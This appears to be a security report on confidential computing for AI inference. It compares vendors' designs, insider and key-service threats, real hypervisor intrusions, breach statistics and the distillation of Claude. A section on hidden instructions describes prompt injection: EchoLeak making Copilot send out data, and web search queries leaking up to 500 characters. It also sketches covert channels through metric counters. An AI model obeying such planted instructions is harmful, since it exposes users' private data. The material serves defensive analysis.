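Whoever compiles the loader could add something that isn't in its source code, so reading the source isn't enough. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer that no single party have that power. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, so the parties can each build the loader and compare results. If the build isn't reproducible, they can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with the source, or rely on a version that a third party has built and checked. The build tools also need to be trustworthy. Researchers showed in 2016 that one build process for Intel SGX enclaves downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

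The design applies only while the model is answering requests. Weights usually exist unencrypted during training, and a poorly secured backup from that stage could expose them despite the later protection.

### How Apple, Google and Meta differ

Apple, Google and Meta run confidential inference services for phone users, mainly to hide prompts from their own staff. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the system Apple introduced on its own servers in 2024. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the work would move to Google's data centres. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) covers Google's own service, and Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated in October 2026) covers AI features for private messages.

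| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the hardware | Apple, with its own chips; also Google, with Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs | Google, with AMD processors and its own AI chips (TPUs) | Meta, with AMD processors and NVIDIA H100s |
| Who can inspect the software | Anyone can examine the compiled programs; Apple publishes only part of the source | Auditors can examine programs and source; the public gets digests | Eligible researchers can examine the compiled programs; models and system prompts stay private |
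| How it handles physical tampering | Imaging of components, tamper switches and routing that hides who sent a request; on Google's servers, a hardware ledger and two roots of trust | Guarded buildings, encrypted memory and a relay that hides users' network addresses | Guarded buildings, encrypted processor memory, a relay and a public log of authorised processors |
| What leaves in logs | Only entries and metrics specified in advance | Nothing by default, with exceptions set for each kind of data | Approved log lines, redacted error reports and numerical counters |

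Apple gives outsiders the most to examine, but Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues still had to reverse-engineer the software on Apple's devices for *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026). The builds are not reproducible, and some of the service's behaviour differed from Apple's documents. Each request carries a token that proves the device may use the service. Apple calls these one-time tokens, but the researchers could use the same one two to five times. Apple's servers also accepted a second kind of token with its signature blanked out. The published source code includes a check for that, so anyone who had read only the source would have assumed the check was running.

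Google's service requires more trust in Google. A user's phone checks the attestation of the first server it contacts, and that server then relies on Google's internal systems to verify the machines that run the model. Outsiders can use the published digests to confirm that a program hasn't changed, but not to learn what it does. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the first server's source code and several other components for Google. Google has also promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

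Audits also go out of date. In August 2025, an NCC Group (2025) review of WhatsApp's message summaries covered logging, metrics and the model's instructions, among other things. Trail of Bits had also examined Meta's service before its launch and found several flaws that broke the privacy promise, all since fixed. But Meta updates the base image of its servers about once a week. If it has kept to that schedule, it has updated the image more than 60 times since those reviews. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) is a different kind of review, in which Ernst & Young reports on a full year of controls over how Apple sets up its servers.

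The companies also differ in how seriously they take the threat from someone with physical access to the hardware. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker may break into an individual server and read what it is processing. It takes detailed images of the components before sealing each machine, and an outside observer watches the checks when the machine reaches the data centre. Apple also designed the service so that a successful attacker would get some prompts but couldn't choose whose. An outside company's relay hides the user's network address, and the phone encrypts each request for only a few servers, chosen by a system that has no information about who the user is.

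On Google's servers, Apple depends partly on Intel TDX, which TEE.fail and DDRop both broke. Apple says it requires evidence from at least two hardware vendors for the most important components. A stolen Intel key alone should therefore not be enough to impersonate one of these servers. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026.

The links between Meta's H100s are unencrypted, and Meta relies partly on their speed and the lack of commercial tapping equipment to protect them. This is reasonable for now, but TEE.fail invalidated a similar argument about the memory bus.

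### Flaws in the server and in settings that nobody measured

NVIDIA states that its technology doesn't protect against vulnerable inference code inside the guest. If an attacker sends a request that exploits a bug in the server, the attacker's code runs where the plaintext is. Meta notes that each of its confidential guests serves several users, so one break-in could expose other people's messages. The attacker could probably copy the weights too.

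Ordinary software security helps here. Apple handles incoming data in a separate process and regularly restarts the shared inference software, which limits what an intruder can reach and for how long. On Google's servers, Apple keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine. Meta stores its models in a format that cannot carry executable code and runs the server in a container with few routes to the outside.

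A flaw can also lie in something the attestation report doesn't cover. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27* describes CVE-2026-20685, a bug in the first ordinary program to run when one of Apple's servers starts. It let someone write files with full administrator rights during start-up. Attestation showed which software was installed but didn't cover the writable configuration files, so altered settings would not have changed the report. Apple has fixed the bug, which it rated 6.5 out of 10 for severity. After its work on WhatsApp, Trail of Bits similarly advised developers to measure every important input and validate anything they don't measure.

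Even after a bug is fixed, an attacker with access to the host can start the old, flawed image, and it will pass attestation as long as the key service still accepts it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and advise removing an image's access to keys as soon as the image is retired. Meta issues a new list of revoked images every three hours, but each list's signature is valid for 24 hours, so a malicious host could probably hold back the new list and keep using a revoked image for up to a day.

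### Prompts in logs and metrics

A server can leak prompts without an attacker. An engineer investigating a fault may turn on detailed logging, or a new release may record requests by accident. Apple gives the example of a load balancer that decrypts traffic and logs thousands of requests during a troubleshooting session. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the program is authorised to read the prompt and writes it to the log itself.

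The remedy is to restrict what can leave the TEE and make that restriction part of the measured software. Apple's servers have no general-purpose logging or remote shell. Meta's filter discards any log line that doesn't match an approved pattern, and the patterns are built into the attested image, so an administrator can't loosen them on a running server.

Numerical metrics can leak user data. Meta exports counters from its applications without filtering them inside the TEE because it reasons that numbers don't contain user data. But a malicious program could encode a prompt in the counter values, for example by setting a counter to 72 and then 105, the standard character codes for "H" and "i". In its developer documentation, Google treats detailed metrics as a possible covert channel and describes a policy file that limits what a program may export. Meta reviews its counters and lets researchers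 examine the programs, so someone might well find such code, though perhaps not before it had run.

### An employee who can sign a new server image

If a company runs its model on rented confidential servers, an employee who can sign new server images without anyone else's approval could steal both the prompts and the model. The employee could add a few lines of code that copy every decrypted prompt and the decrypted weights to their own storage account, then sign the image and start it.

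The hardware measures this image correctly and signs an honest report about it. What happens next depends on the company's other controls:

| Control | Effect on the employee's plan |
|---|---|
| Memory encryption | None, because the new code runs inside the protected area |
| Key service that accepts any image with the company's signature | None; it releases the key and the employee gets the weights |
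| Key service that accepts only listed digests | Blocks the image until someone adds its digest |
| User's app that accepts only images in a public log | Protects prompts until someone logs the image, which leaves lasting evidence |
| Code review before the build server signs | Stops the plan, unless the reviewers miss the added lines |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Block the copying, unless the employee can use a permitted route |

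These controls offer little protection if the same employee runs all of them. The person who signs images shouldn't also be able to edit the key service's policy, change the network rules or skip the review. Anthropic requires review by several engineers, and Meta says it builds its images in restricted environments with review by more than one person. These measures move the risk to whoever administers the build server, so the server needs at least as much protection as the weights.

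A public log mostly helps people discover the theft afterwards. Apple promises to publish each image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out first, so a malicious image could serve users for weeks before any outsider could examine it. The log would still deter an employee who expected to stay at the company, and it would make a secret version for one targeted user much harder to hide. Only Apple can approve the software that runs on Google's servers, so a Google employee couldn't carry out this plan, but an Apple employee with enough authority might.

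The danger to users is greater when the model provider is dishonest. NVIDIA lists a malicious guest image from the model provider as a threat that its technology doesn't stop. A hospital that runs someone else's encrypted model on its own servers can't read the weights, but it can block the guest's outgoing connections. It can also require reproducible builds or an outside audit before it sends any patient records to the model.

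### Whoever controls the key release

An administrator of the key service can steal the weights without touching the server image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage and the key that protects them, then edits the key's policy to grant themselves access. The TEE remains intact throughout. Who could do this depends on where the model owner puts the key service.

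| Where the key service runs | Who could release the key improperly | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In the model owner's account with the cloud provider | Anyone who controls the account, or the provider | Both the account and the provider have to be trustworthy |
| On the model owner's own machine | Anyone who controls that machine | The owner must build it securely and check attestation correctly |
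| Inside the TEE | No outside administrator, if the software is sound | Hard to build, and some TEEs have no lasting storage for the key |

The cloud provider's own key service is the easiest to use, since it may already support attestation. But a model owner who chooses it still has to trust the provider. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* calls for keys that stay inside the TEE when a model is dangerous enough to attract the most capable attackers. It also calls for a TEE that protects against physical attacks, which current Intel and AMD servers do only in part.

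The model owner can also take simpler precautions, such as recording every use of the key and keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the model. The owner should guard the encrypted weights too, because a thief could store a copy and wait for a leaked key or an advance in code-breaking.

### Instructions hidden in the input

A language model reads its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the model will process, which is called prompt injection. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. Running Copilot in a TEE would not by itself have prevented this, because the program that leaked the data was authorized to read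 it.

Some features built on Meta's service can search the web. The model writes a query from the user's prompt and the conversation, and the query leaves the TEE in plaintext, passes through Meta's ordinary systems and goes to a search company. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement, in the same document that describes these searches, that prompt injection can't expose messages to outside parties because features built on the service don't share data with anyone else.

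Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, partly because of prompt injection. Up to 500 characters could still get out:

5 queries × 100 characters = 500 characters

That is enough for a name, an address and a medical complaint. The person who planted the instruction might never see the query, but Meta and the search company could, even though the service is meant to keep messages hidden from Meta. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the query, but the text itself may reveal it. Users can read the queries afterwards, but the surest protection is to turn web search off.

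### An agent's calls to outside tools

Web search is a simple case of a wider problem, because an AI agent carrying out a task in several steps may also use a calendar, a database or a payment service. Forough and colleagues place the model, its working memory and its passwords inside the protected area, but most of the tools and storage lie outside. If an agent books a clinic appointment, the clinic's system needs the patient's name and the reason for the visit. Encryption can protect that message in transit, but the clinic and any company that runs its software can read it.

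Hidden instructions could also make an agent misuse its passwords. The useful controls limit what an agent may do: a short list of permitted tools, a check on each call before it leaves the TEE, and the user's approval for sensitive actions. Agents that run commands on a computer also need isolation from the rest of the system. Forough and colleagues cite tests in which more than 75% of malicious commands succeeded against agents without this isolation. A tool could run in its own TEE and prove this through attestation, but Forough and colleagues found no established framework that protects an agent's whole workflow.

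This will matter more as confidential services take on such tasks. Apple expanded to Google's servers partly to support models that use tools, and its security guide now has an appendix on a "tool gateway protocol", according to a contents list captured by ConductAtlas.

### Message sizes and timing

Encryption hides what a message contains but not how long it is or when it was sent. The *Security Model* from Cohere, a company that sells language models, lists message timing and size and the choice of model among the things observers can still see.

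Chatbots often send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. AES-GCM ciphertext is as long as the plaintext plus a 16-byte tag, so if a service sends each piece separately, "Yes" takes up 19 bytes and "Unfortunately" takes up 29, not counting headers. Someone watching the network can't read either word but can tell a short one from a long one. The sequence of lengths may give clues to the subject, especially if the observer can guess the likely answers.

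A service can reduce this leak by padding messages to a standard size or sending several pieces at once, though this slows the service or uses more bandwidth. Meta conceals the amount of traffic between its main server and the models that classify users' messages, because that amount could reveal how a model classified a message.

Timing can also undermine anonymity. The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that NCC Group found a timing leak in the relay that hides users' network addresses. The leak might let someone identify who sent a request, though the prompt itself would stay encrypted. Google rated the risk as low.

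### Copying a model by asking it questions

An authorised user can copy much of what a model does without seeing its weights, by sending it a large number of prompts and training another model to imitate the answers. The copy will be inexact, but it may be good enough to compete with the original on the tasks the user chose. The TEE does not prevent this, because the service is meant to answer an authorised user's prompts.

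Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that protecting a model includes defending it against this kind of extraction, but their design doesn't specify how. The usual controls are request limits, identity checks on new accounts, and monitoring for suspicious patterns of questions. Monitoring conflicts with the privacy of prompts, because a company that can't read requests or tell which ones came from the same person will struggle to notice someone working through a long list of questions. The company could run the monitoring inside the TEE and let out only a warning, but users would then have to trust the monitoring program too.

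Apple limits how many tokens it issues to each device, which caps the number of anonymous requests. The token reuse that Dittmar and colleagues found weakens this cap, since a device with 100 tokens could make 200 to 500 requests. Apple doesn't offer a general chat interface to the model, but the researchers could send it any prompt after turning off a security feature on their own Mac. Between December 2025 and March 2026, they ran several standard benchmarks on it. They were measuring the model and didn't try to copy it, but someone training an imitation would need the same kind of answers they collected.

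## Real intrusions that reached the hypervisor

Researchers carried out the attacks on encrypted memory described so far, mostly on their own machines, but spies and criminals have also reached hypervisors. Several well-documented cases involve VMware vSphere, which many companies use to run virtual machines on their own servers. vSphere consists of ESXi, the hypervisor on each server, and vCenter, the server that manages all the hypervisors. An intruder with administrator rights on vCenter can copy, pause or delete any virtual machine without finding a flaw in ESXi.

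The victims appear to have run ordinary guests, so their cases show what an intruder can do where data-in-use encryption is absent.

### BRICKSTORM: more than a year inside vCenter

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives intruders lasting remote access to a machine. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, had investigated since March 2025. The victims included law firms, software companies and outsourcing firms. Mandiant attributes the break-ins to a suspected Chinese group, UNC5221, and others close to it. The intruders stayed undetected for 393 days on average.

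Investigators often couldn't tell how the intruders had got in, because the victims' logs didn't go back far enough. In at least one case, the intruders used a zero-day, a flaw exploited before a fix exists. In several, they first planted BRICKSTORM on a network appliance, then logged in to vCenter with an administrator's password they had probably captured there. On one vCenter server, they also added code to the login page that could record users' passwords.

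In at least two cases, the intruders had vCenter clone guests that held passwords, such as password vaults and domain controllers (the servers that check logins on a Windows network). According to one log, vCenter copied a domain controller in just over four minutes, and the intruders deleted the copy about 24 minutes later. They never switched the clones on, so the security software on them never ran. An intruder can take the password database from a clone that is switched off by opening its disk as files. The group also read the email of key employees and downloaded source code.

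According to VPN Central's *Rogue VM in VMware vSphere Tied to Muddled Libra Reveals Clear TTPs*, a criminal group called Muddled Libra also created its own virtual machine in one victim's network in September 2025, about two hours after getting in. The group then shut down the domain controllers, attached their disks to the new machine and copied the password database.

*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by the US agencies CISA and NSA and Canada's Cyber Centre, traces the intruders' path through one organisation. On 11 April 2024 they entered a web server through a web shell, a planted program that runs commands sent to it over the web. Investigators don't know who planted it or when. The same day, the intruders used a service account's password to log in to a domain controller and copy its password database.

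A day later they copied a second database from a domain controller on the internal network. It gave them the login of a managed service provider, an outside company that runs systems for its clients, and they used that login to get into vCenter. They also took cryptographic keys from the server that handles single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many services. They kept access through BRICKSTORM until at least 3 September 2025, 510 days after they entered the web server.

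These intruders got both password databases by logging in to the guests, before they reached vCenter. Encrypting the guests' memory would not have stopped them.

### The 2026 attacks on vCenter

Google now calls UNC5221 Armory Castle. In 2026 the group exploited zero-days in BeyondTrust Remote Support, a tool for controlling computers remotely, and then in vCenter, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARMORY CASTLE Exploits vSphere* (2026).

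The vCenter flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, let anyone who could reach the server over the network become an administrator without a password. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, reports that the attacks began in early September. Broadcom, which owns VMware, released a fix about eleven weeks later, on 19 November. Some of the victims had promptly installed the fix for a similar flaw from July but were still compromised.

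The intruders stole vCenter's directory database and created an administrator account for later use. The database included the key vCenter uses to sign login tokens, which let them forge tokens and get further into the hypervisors and guests. Changing users' passwords doesn't stop this forgery, because the tokens depend on the signing key.

### Fire Ant: passwords taken from guests' memory

Fire Ant, a campaign the security firm Sygnia described in 2025, is the clearest of these cases of intruders reading guests' memory. The attackers got in through a vCenter flaw that let them run code without logging in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prolonged Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign Targets VMware Appliances*. They then took control of the hypervisors and used memory snapshots, an ordinary VMware feature, to read the guests' memory.

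A memory snapshot saves a guest's memory to a file so that the guest can later resume from that moment. Copying many gigabytes takes time, so ESXi lets the guest keep running and flags the pages not yet saved. If the guest tries to change a flagged page, ESXi saves the old contents before allowing the change. VMware says this greatly reduces the interruption for guests with a lot of memory. A victim may therefore not notice the snapshot. The open-source tool Volatility can then reconstruct the guest's running programs and network connections from the file.

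The intruders used a copy of Volatility renamed "UpdateApp" to extract login credentials from the snapshots, as Hack The Box describes. The snapshots included those of domain controllers, according to The Hacker News' *ESXi Hosts and vCenter Environments* (2025). The intruders later deleted snapshots to hide their activity. When investigators tried to remove the group, it broke back into some machines and sometimes named its programs after forensic tools. Sygnia's head of incident response, Mazor, told The Record that the attackers were "definitely" after strategic intelligence.

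An intruder could use the same methods to search for data other than passwords, such as users' prompts in the memory of an ordinary guest running a chatbot.

### Escaping from a guest

The intruders in these cases reached the hypervisor through its management server. It is also possible to attack a hypervisor from inside one of its own guests, which is called a virtual machine escape. On 4 March 2025, Broadcom published fixes for three ESXi flaws that together allow this:

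| Flaw | Severity | What it gives someone with administrator rights in a guest |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-22226 | 7.1 | Leaked memory from the host process that serves the guest |
| CVE-2025-22224 | 9.3 | The ability to run code in that process |
| CVE-2025-22225 | 8.2 | A way out of the process's sandbox into the hypervisor's kernel |

Attackers had already exploited all three VMware flaws. Broadcom gave no details of the attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploit for VMware Zero-Day Flaws Likely Built a Year Before Public Disclosure*, so it is not public how long they lasted or what the attackers took.

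In a later, better documented case, the security firm Huntress found intruders using an escape toolkit in December 2025. Huntress links the toolkit to the three flaws with moderate confidence. According to its report, *The Great VM Escape*, the intruders probably entered through a compromised VPN. They then used a domain administrator's account to install the toolkit on a domain controller. The toolkit worked on 155 builds of ESXi and could leave a backdoor on the hypervisor. One component dated from November 2023, 16 months before the fixes.

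The intruders had begun packing files from a shared network drive when Huntress stopped them. Huntress thinks the attack could have ended in ransomware but doesn't describe the intruders reading other guests' memory. Ransomware groups are exploiting CVE-2025-22225, according to Arete's *2025 VMware ESXi Vulnerability Exploited by Ransomware Groups*. The hypervisor attracts them because from there they can encrypt the disks of every guest on a server at once.

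### What a confidential virtual machine would have stopped

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) would have blocked one of the main methods used in these cases, and a disk key that the guest receives only after passing attestation would have countered another.

| What the intruders did | Case | CVM alone | CVM with a disk key released after attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted passwords from memory snapshots | Fire Ant | Stops it | Stops it |
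| Copied guests' disks | BRICKSTORM, Muddled Libra | No effect | The copy is unreadable |
| Logged in with stolen passwords or forged tokens | BRICKSTORM, Armory Castle | No effect | No effect |
| Encrypted disks for ransom | Ransomware groups | No effect | No effect |

The first row assumes the hardware protection holds. A snapshot of a CVM would give the intruder ciphertext or a fixed pattern, but an intruder who controls the hypervisor could try an attack like BreakFAST on an unpatched AMD server.

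Infosecurity Magazine reports that Fire Ant also ran commands inside guests from the hypervisor, without the guests' passwords. Memory encryption doesn't address this method. VMware normally runs such commands through a helper program installed in the guest. A CVM that included this program would still carry out the host's commands, so its owner has to leave the program out.

Encryption protects a copied disk only if the intruder can't get the key. If a key service releases the key only to an attested guest, an intruder who opens a cloned disk on another machine finds ciphertext. The intruder could instead start the clone as a CVM, which might well pass attestation and receive the key because its software is unchanged. But the intruder would still have to log in, and the clone's security software would be running, which the BRICKSTORM group took care to avoid. An old clone with a known flaw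 would be easier to break into, so the key service has to stop accepting outdated software.

VMware has its own encryption for guests. Carrera (2026), in *vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware*, recommends it for domain controllers and password vaults, with a separate key server, to protect against stolen disk files and memory snapshots. This is sensible, but the hypervisor itself does the encrypting, so an intruder who controls it could still read the guest's memory while the guest runs.

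Where the key service runs also matters. If it is an ordinary guest under the compromised vCenter, an intruder can clone it and look for the keys on its disk. Carrera notes that many companies run their domain controllers as guests under the same vCenter that relies on them for logins. Running the key service as a CVM would help, but not against a stolen administrator password. In one BRICKSTORM case, the intruders logged in to a password vault as an administrator and apparently extracted every password in it.

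A ransomware attacker doesn't need to read the victim's data. The attacker can encrypt a disk that is already encrypted, and the owner loses the data unless there is a backup the attacker can't reach.

### A company's own servers and a large cloud provider's

These cases are a poor guide to the risk at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The vSphere management server typically sits on a company's internal network, and the company's administrators or contractors have passwords for it, so an intruder who has broken into the company can look for those passwords. A cloud customer has no login to the provider's hypervisor, so stealing the customer's passwords doesn't give an intruder control of it.

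The customer's cloud account is still valuable to an attacker, because its administrators can usually copy disks through the provider's normal controls, much as vCenter administrators can. A hospital that runs a language model on its own vSphere servers has to protect vCenter as carefully as the model. If it rents servers from a large provider, its cloud account is the closest equivalent to vCenter.

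Guest escapes are more relevant to the cloud, where anyone with a payment card can start a guest on the same host as someone else's. The Linux KVM flaw mentioned earlier shows that such attacks are possible outside VMware. A CVM would help most against these attacks, since its memory should stay unreadable even if an attacker escapes from a neighbouring guest.

### Why many intrusions leave little evidence

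The known intrusions may be an undercount, because intrusions into hypervisors are hard to detect. According to Carrera, standard endpoint security software doesn't run on vCenter or ESXi, and vCenter keeps no remote record of commands typed into its underlying operating system. Huntress found that the backdoor in the intrusion it investigated exchanged data with guests over a channel inside the server, which firewalls and network monitors can't detect.

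Skilled intruders also remove evidence. In early 2026, Armory Castle exploited an ESXi flaw that let an administrator do certain things without leaving a log entry (The Hacker News, *China-Linked Hackers Exploited VMware ESX Zero-Day to Reduce Audit Trail Visibility*, 2026). The flaw scored only 2.7 out of 10, presumably because it gives an attacker no new access, but that score greatly understates its value to spies who already had administrator rights.

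In several BRICKSTORM cases, someone had removed the backdoor from the machines, and investigators found it only in old backups. At one victim organization, the intruders installed a new copy after the investigation had begun and set it to stay silent until a date months later.

Recorded cases probably understate memory reading more than they understate disk copying. When an intruder clones a disk or takes a snapshot through vCenter, vCenter logs it, and the entry may survive. An intruder running code in the hypervisor can read a guest's memory directly without taking a snapshot, so no such entry is created.

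Physical tampering would be harder still to detect. The intruders in these cases worked over the network, as far as investigators could trace them, and TEE.fail reports no known use of its tap outside the laboratory. But a passive tap leaves no trace in the server's software. The evidence would be the device itself, camera footage or an unexplained restart, and the attacker can remove the device afterwards.

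A simple calculation shows how little an absence of records would prove. Suppose attackers had used ten taps, and investigators had a 5% chance of discovering each one. The chance that none would come to light is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The 5% figure is invented and may be generous, since the BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed for more than a year even though they left files and log entries behind.

The intruders in these cases didn't need such tampering, which is a better reason to think it is rare. They took passwords, signing keys, email and source code over the network, without the risk of being caught opening a server. This reason is weaker for a company whose valuable model weights are already hard to reach with a stolen password.

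## How memory inspection compares with other ways of losing prompts and weights

Most data breaches begin with an unpatched flaw, a deceived employee or a stolen password. Published statistics don't separately count cases where someone read a guest's memory from outside, so any comparison has to combine those statistics with a few AI cases and a rough estimate of what each kind of loss would cost.

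### How breaches begin

The main figures come from two annual studies. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, by the US telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon collects cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and incident response firms, and counts a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* covers only the targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025.

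| First known step | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing by email (Verizon also counts text messages) | 16% | 6% |
| Deceiving someone in a live conversation, often by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Using stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Taking over access from an earlier intrusion | No figure | 10% |

Mandiant's figures for credentials and earlier intrusions come from SecurityWeek. Verizon's percentages leave out breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders who misused their access.

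The table understates the importance of passwords because it shows only how attackers first got in. Verizon found that attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches. Its figure for credentials as the first step fell from 22% a year earlier partly because Verizon began counting live deception as a separate first step. Without that change, the figure would have been 16%.

Vendors were involved in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, up from 30% the year before. This share overlaps heavily with the figures in the table, because Verizon counts a flaw in a vendor's product as vendor involvement. It also counts thefts of data that a vendor stores and intrusions through a vendor's connection to its customer. In one campaign, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the customer database Salesforce, and used them to take data belonging to many Salesforce customers.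 An AI company that sends prompts to an outside analytics or support tool faces the same kind of risk.

Insiders caused 12% of breaches, mostly by accident. Verizon recorded 1,750 breaches from errors (about 8% of the total) and 766 from deliberate misuse of access (about 3%). Even among the deliberate cases, the most common motive was convenience, as when an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home.

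### Why memory inspection has no line of its own

Both datasets classify a breach by how the attacker got in, and memory inspection usually happens after that. The Fire Ant intruders took passwords from snapshots of VMware guests' memory, but their breach would be classified under exploited flaws because they got in through a flaw in vCenter.

Verizon also records what attackers do after getting in, but its categories are too broad to show whether someone inspected memory. A cloud employee reading a customer's memory would count as misuse, and using an interposer would count as a physical attack.

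In an appendix to the Verizon report, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue points out that an attack enters the data only if it succeeds, someone detects it, and a contributor has access to the case. He also warns against treating the percentages as probabilities. For example, the presence of ransomware in 48% of the breaches doesn't mean a company has a 48% chance of being hit.

Breach statistics favour attacks that victims find out about. Ransomware gangs have to contact their victims to get paid, and in 14% of Mandiant's investigations the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Verizon acknowledges that its sample may contain too much ransomware and is less likely to include classified breaches. Someone who copies a guest's memory has no reason to tell the victim, so the statistics would probably miss many such cases if they existed.

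Sonali Mishra, a product manager at the cloud software company Nutanix, notes in *Running AI Agents Inside TEEs Without Losing Your Mind* (2026) that a cloud provider's hypervisor can read a customer's memory, but finds no "evidence of routine abuse" and credits providers with strong controls. This seems fair for routine abuse, but is less reassuring to a company worried about one targeted theft.

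### Copying, theft and leaks at AI companies

The largest documented attempts to copy AI models were made through the same interface that paying customers use. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of training their own models on Claude's answers, a method called distillation. Distillation is a normal way to make a smaller version of one's own model, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

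| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

The three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with an average of roughly 700 exchanges each. A busy legitimate customer could easily reach that number, so a limit on each account would have done little to stop them. Anthropic instead looked for many accounts sending similar prompts aimed at the same narrow skill. Some of the traffic came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

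Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It has a commercial interest in the accusation and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips. But according to the online journal Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

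None of this involved stealing weights, but it gives would-be thieves a cheaper alternative.

In the best-known criminal case, a jury found the former Google engineer Linwei Ding guilty in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the hardware and software Google uses to train large models. Prosecutors said the thefts began in 2022, three years after he joined Google, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him.

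In August, the judge overturned the seven economic espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew that he would. The seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* was published after the verdict but before this ruling, so it is out of date on the espionage charges. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

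Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, the engineer, Ding, took thousands of pages from one of the world's most technically capable companies. The published accounts describe chip designs and technical documents, not model weights. Data-in-use encryption wouldn't have stopped Ding, because it doesn't prevent employees from copying documents they are allowed to open.

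Prompts are most exposed where a company stores them. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats in plaintext. Verizon notes that security researchers find most such misconfigured databases, and that nobody knows how often attackers have copied the data first.

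Users also expose their own prompts. Verizon found that 67% of people who use AI services on their work computers do so through personal accounts, which their employers can't control. Source code was the most common type of data in the uploads to AI tools that companies' monitoring software flagged. In the average company, more than 15% of users had also installed unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers, and many of these collect what the user is viewing. An employer could pay for a confidential AI service and still lose the same text through an extension.

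### What each kind of loss costs

An attacker who steals one user's password can read that user's saved chats, which may seriously harm that person but affects no one else. An attacker who reads a server's memory can see the prompts of every user whose requests pass through it while the attacker is watching.

Stored logs can expose far more. Suppose a service has 1,000 servers, each of which answers two prompts a second, and keeps its logs for 30 days. These figures are invented. Mandiant's espionage cases lasted a median of 122 days before anyone detected them, so assume an intruder reads one server's memory for that long:

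2 × 86,400 seconds × 122 days ≈ 21 million prompts

2 × 86,400 seconds × 30 days × 1,000 servers ≈ 5.2 billion prompts

A thief who copied the logs once would get about 250 times as many prompts as one who spent four months reading one server's memory. A company that encrypts memory but keeps every prompt in an ordinary database has therefore protected the smaller source of prompts.

Weights differ from prompts because every server that runs a model needs a copy of them. If the model fits on one server, a thief who breaks into one of the 1,000 servers sees only 0.1% of the prompts but can take all of the weights. The company therefore has to protect every server equally well. It also can't revoke stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password.

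An attacker who forges an attestation report, as in TEE.fail, can unlock the weights and make a fake server look confidential to users. The attacker could then read prompts only from users who connect to that server. A dishonest operator who already receives all of a service's traffic could read everyone's prompts, while an outsider would have to divert users first.

The table ranks the routes roughly by how often they appear in the records. The percentages in the first two rows are shares of first steps, while those for errors and misuse are shares of all breaches.

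| Route | Recorded frequency | Likely loss | Does encrypting memory help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, live deception and stolen credentials | 35% (Verizon), 26% (Mandiant) | Whatever the victim's account can open | No |
| Exploited software flaw | 31% (Verizon), 32% (Mandiant) | Whatever the software can reach | Only if the intruder goes through the hypervisor |
| Mistakes, such as an open database | About 8% | Possibly the logs of many users | No |
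| Deliberate misuse by insiders | About 3% | Documents, logs or weights | Only against those who run the host |
| Copying through the interface | Three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 | An imitation of the model | No |
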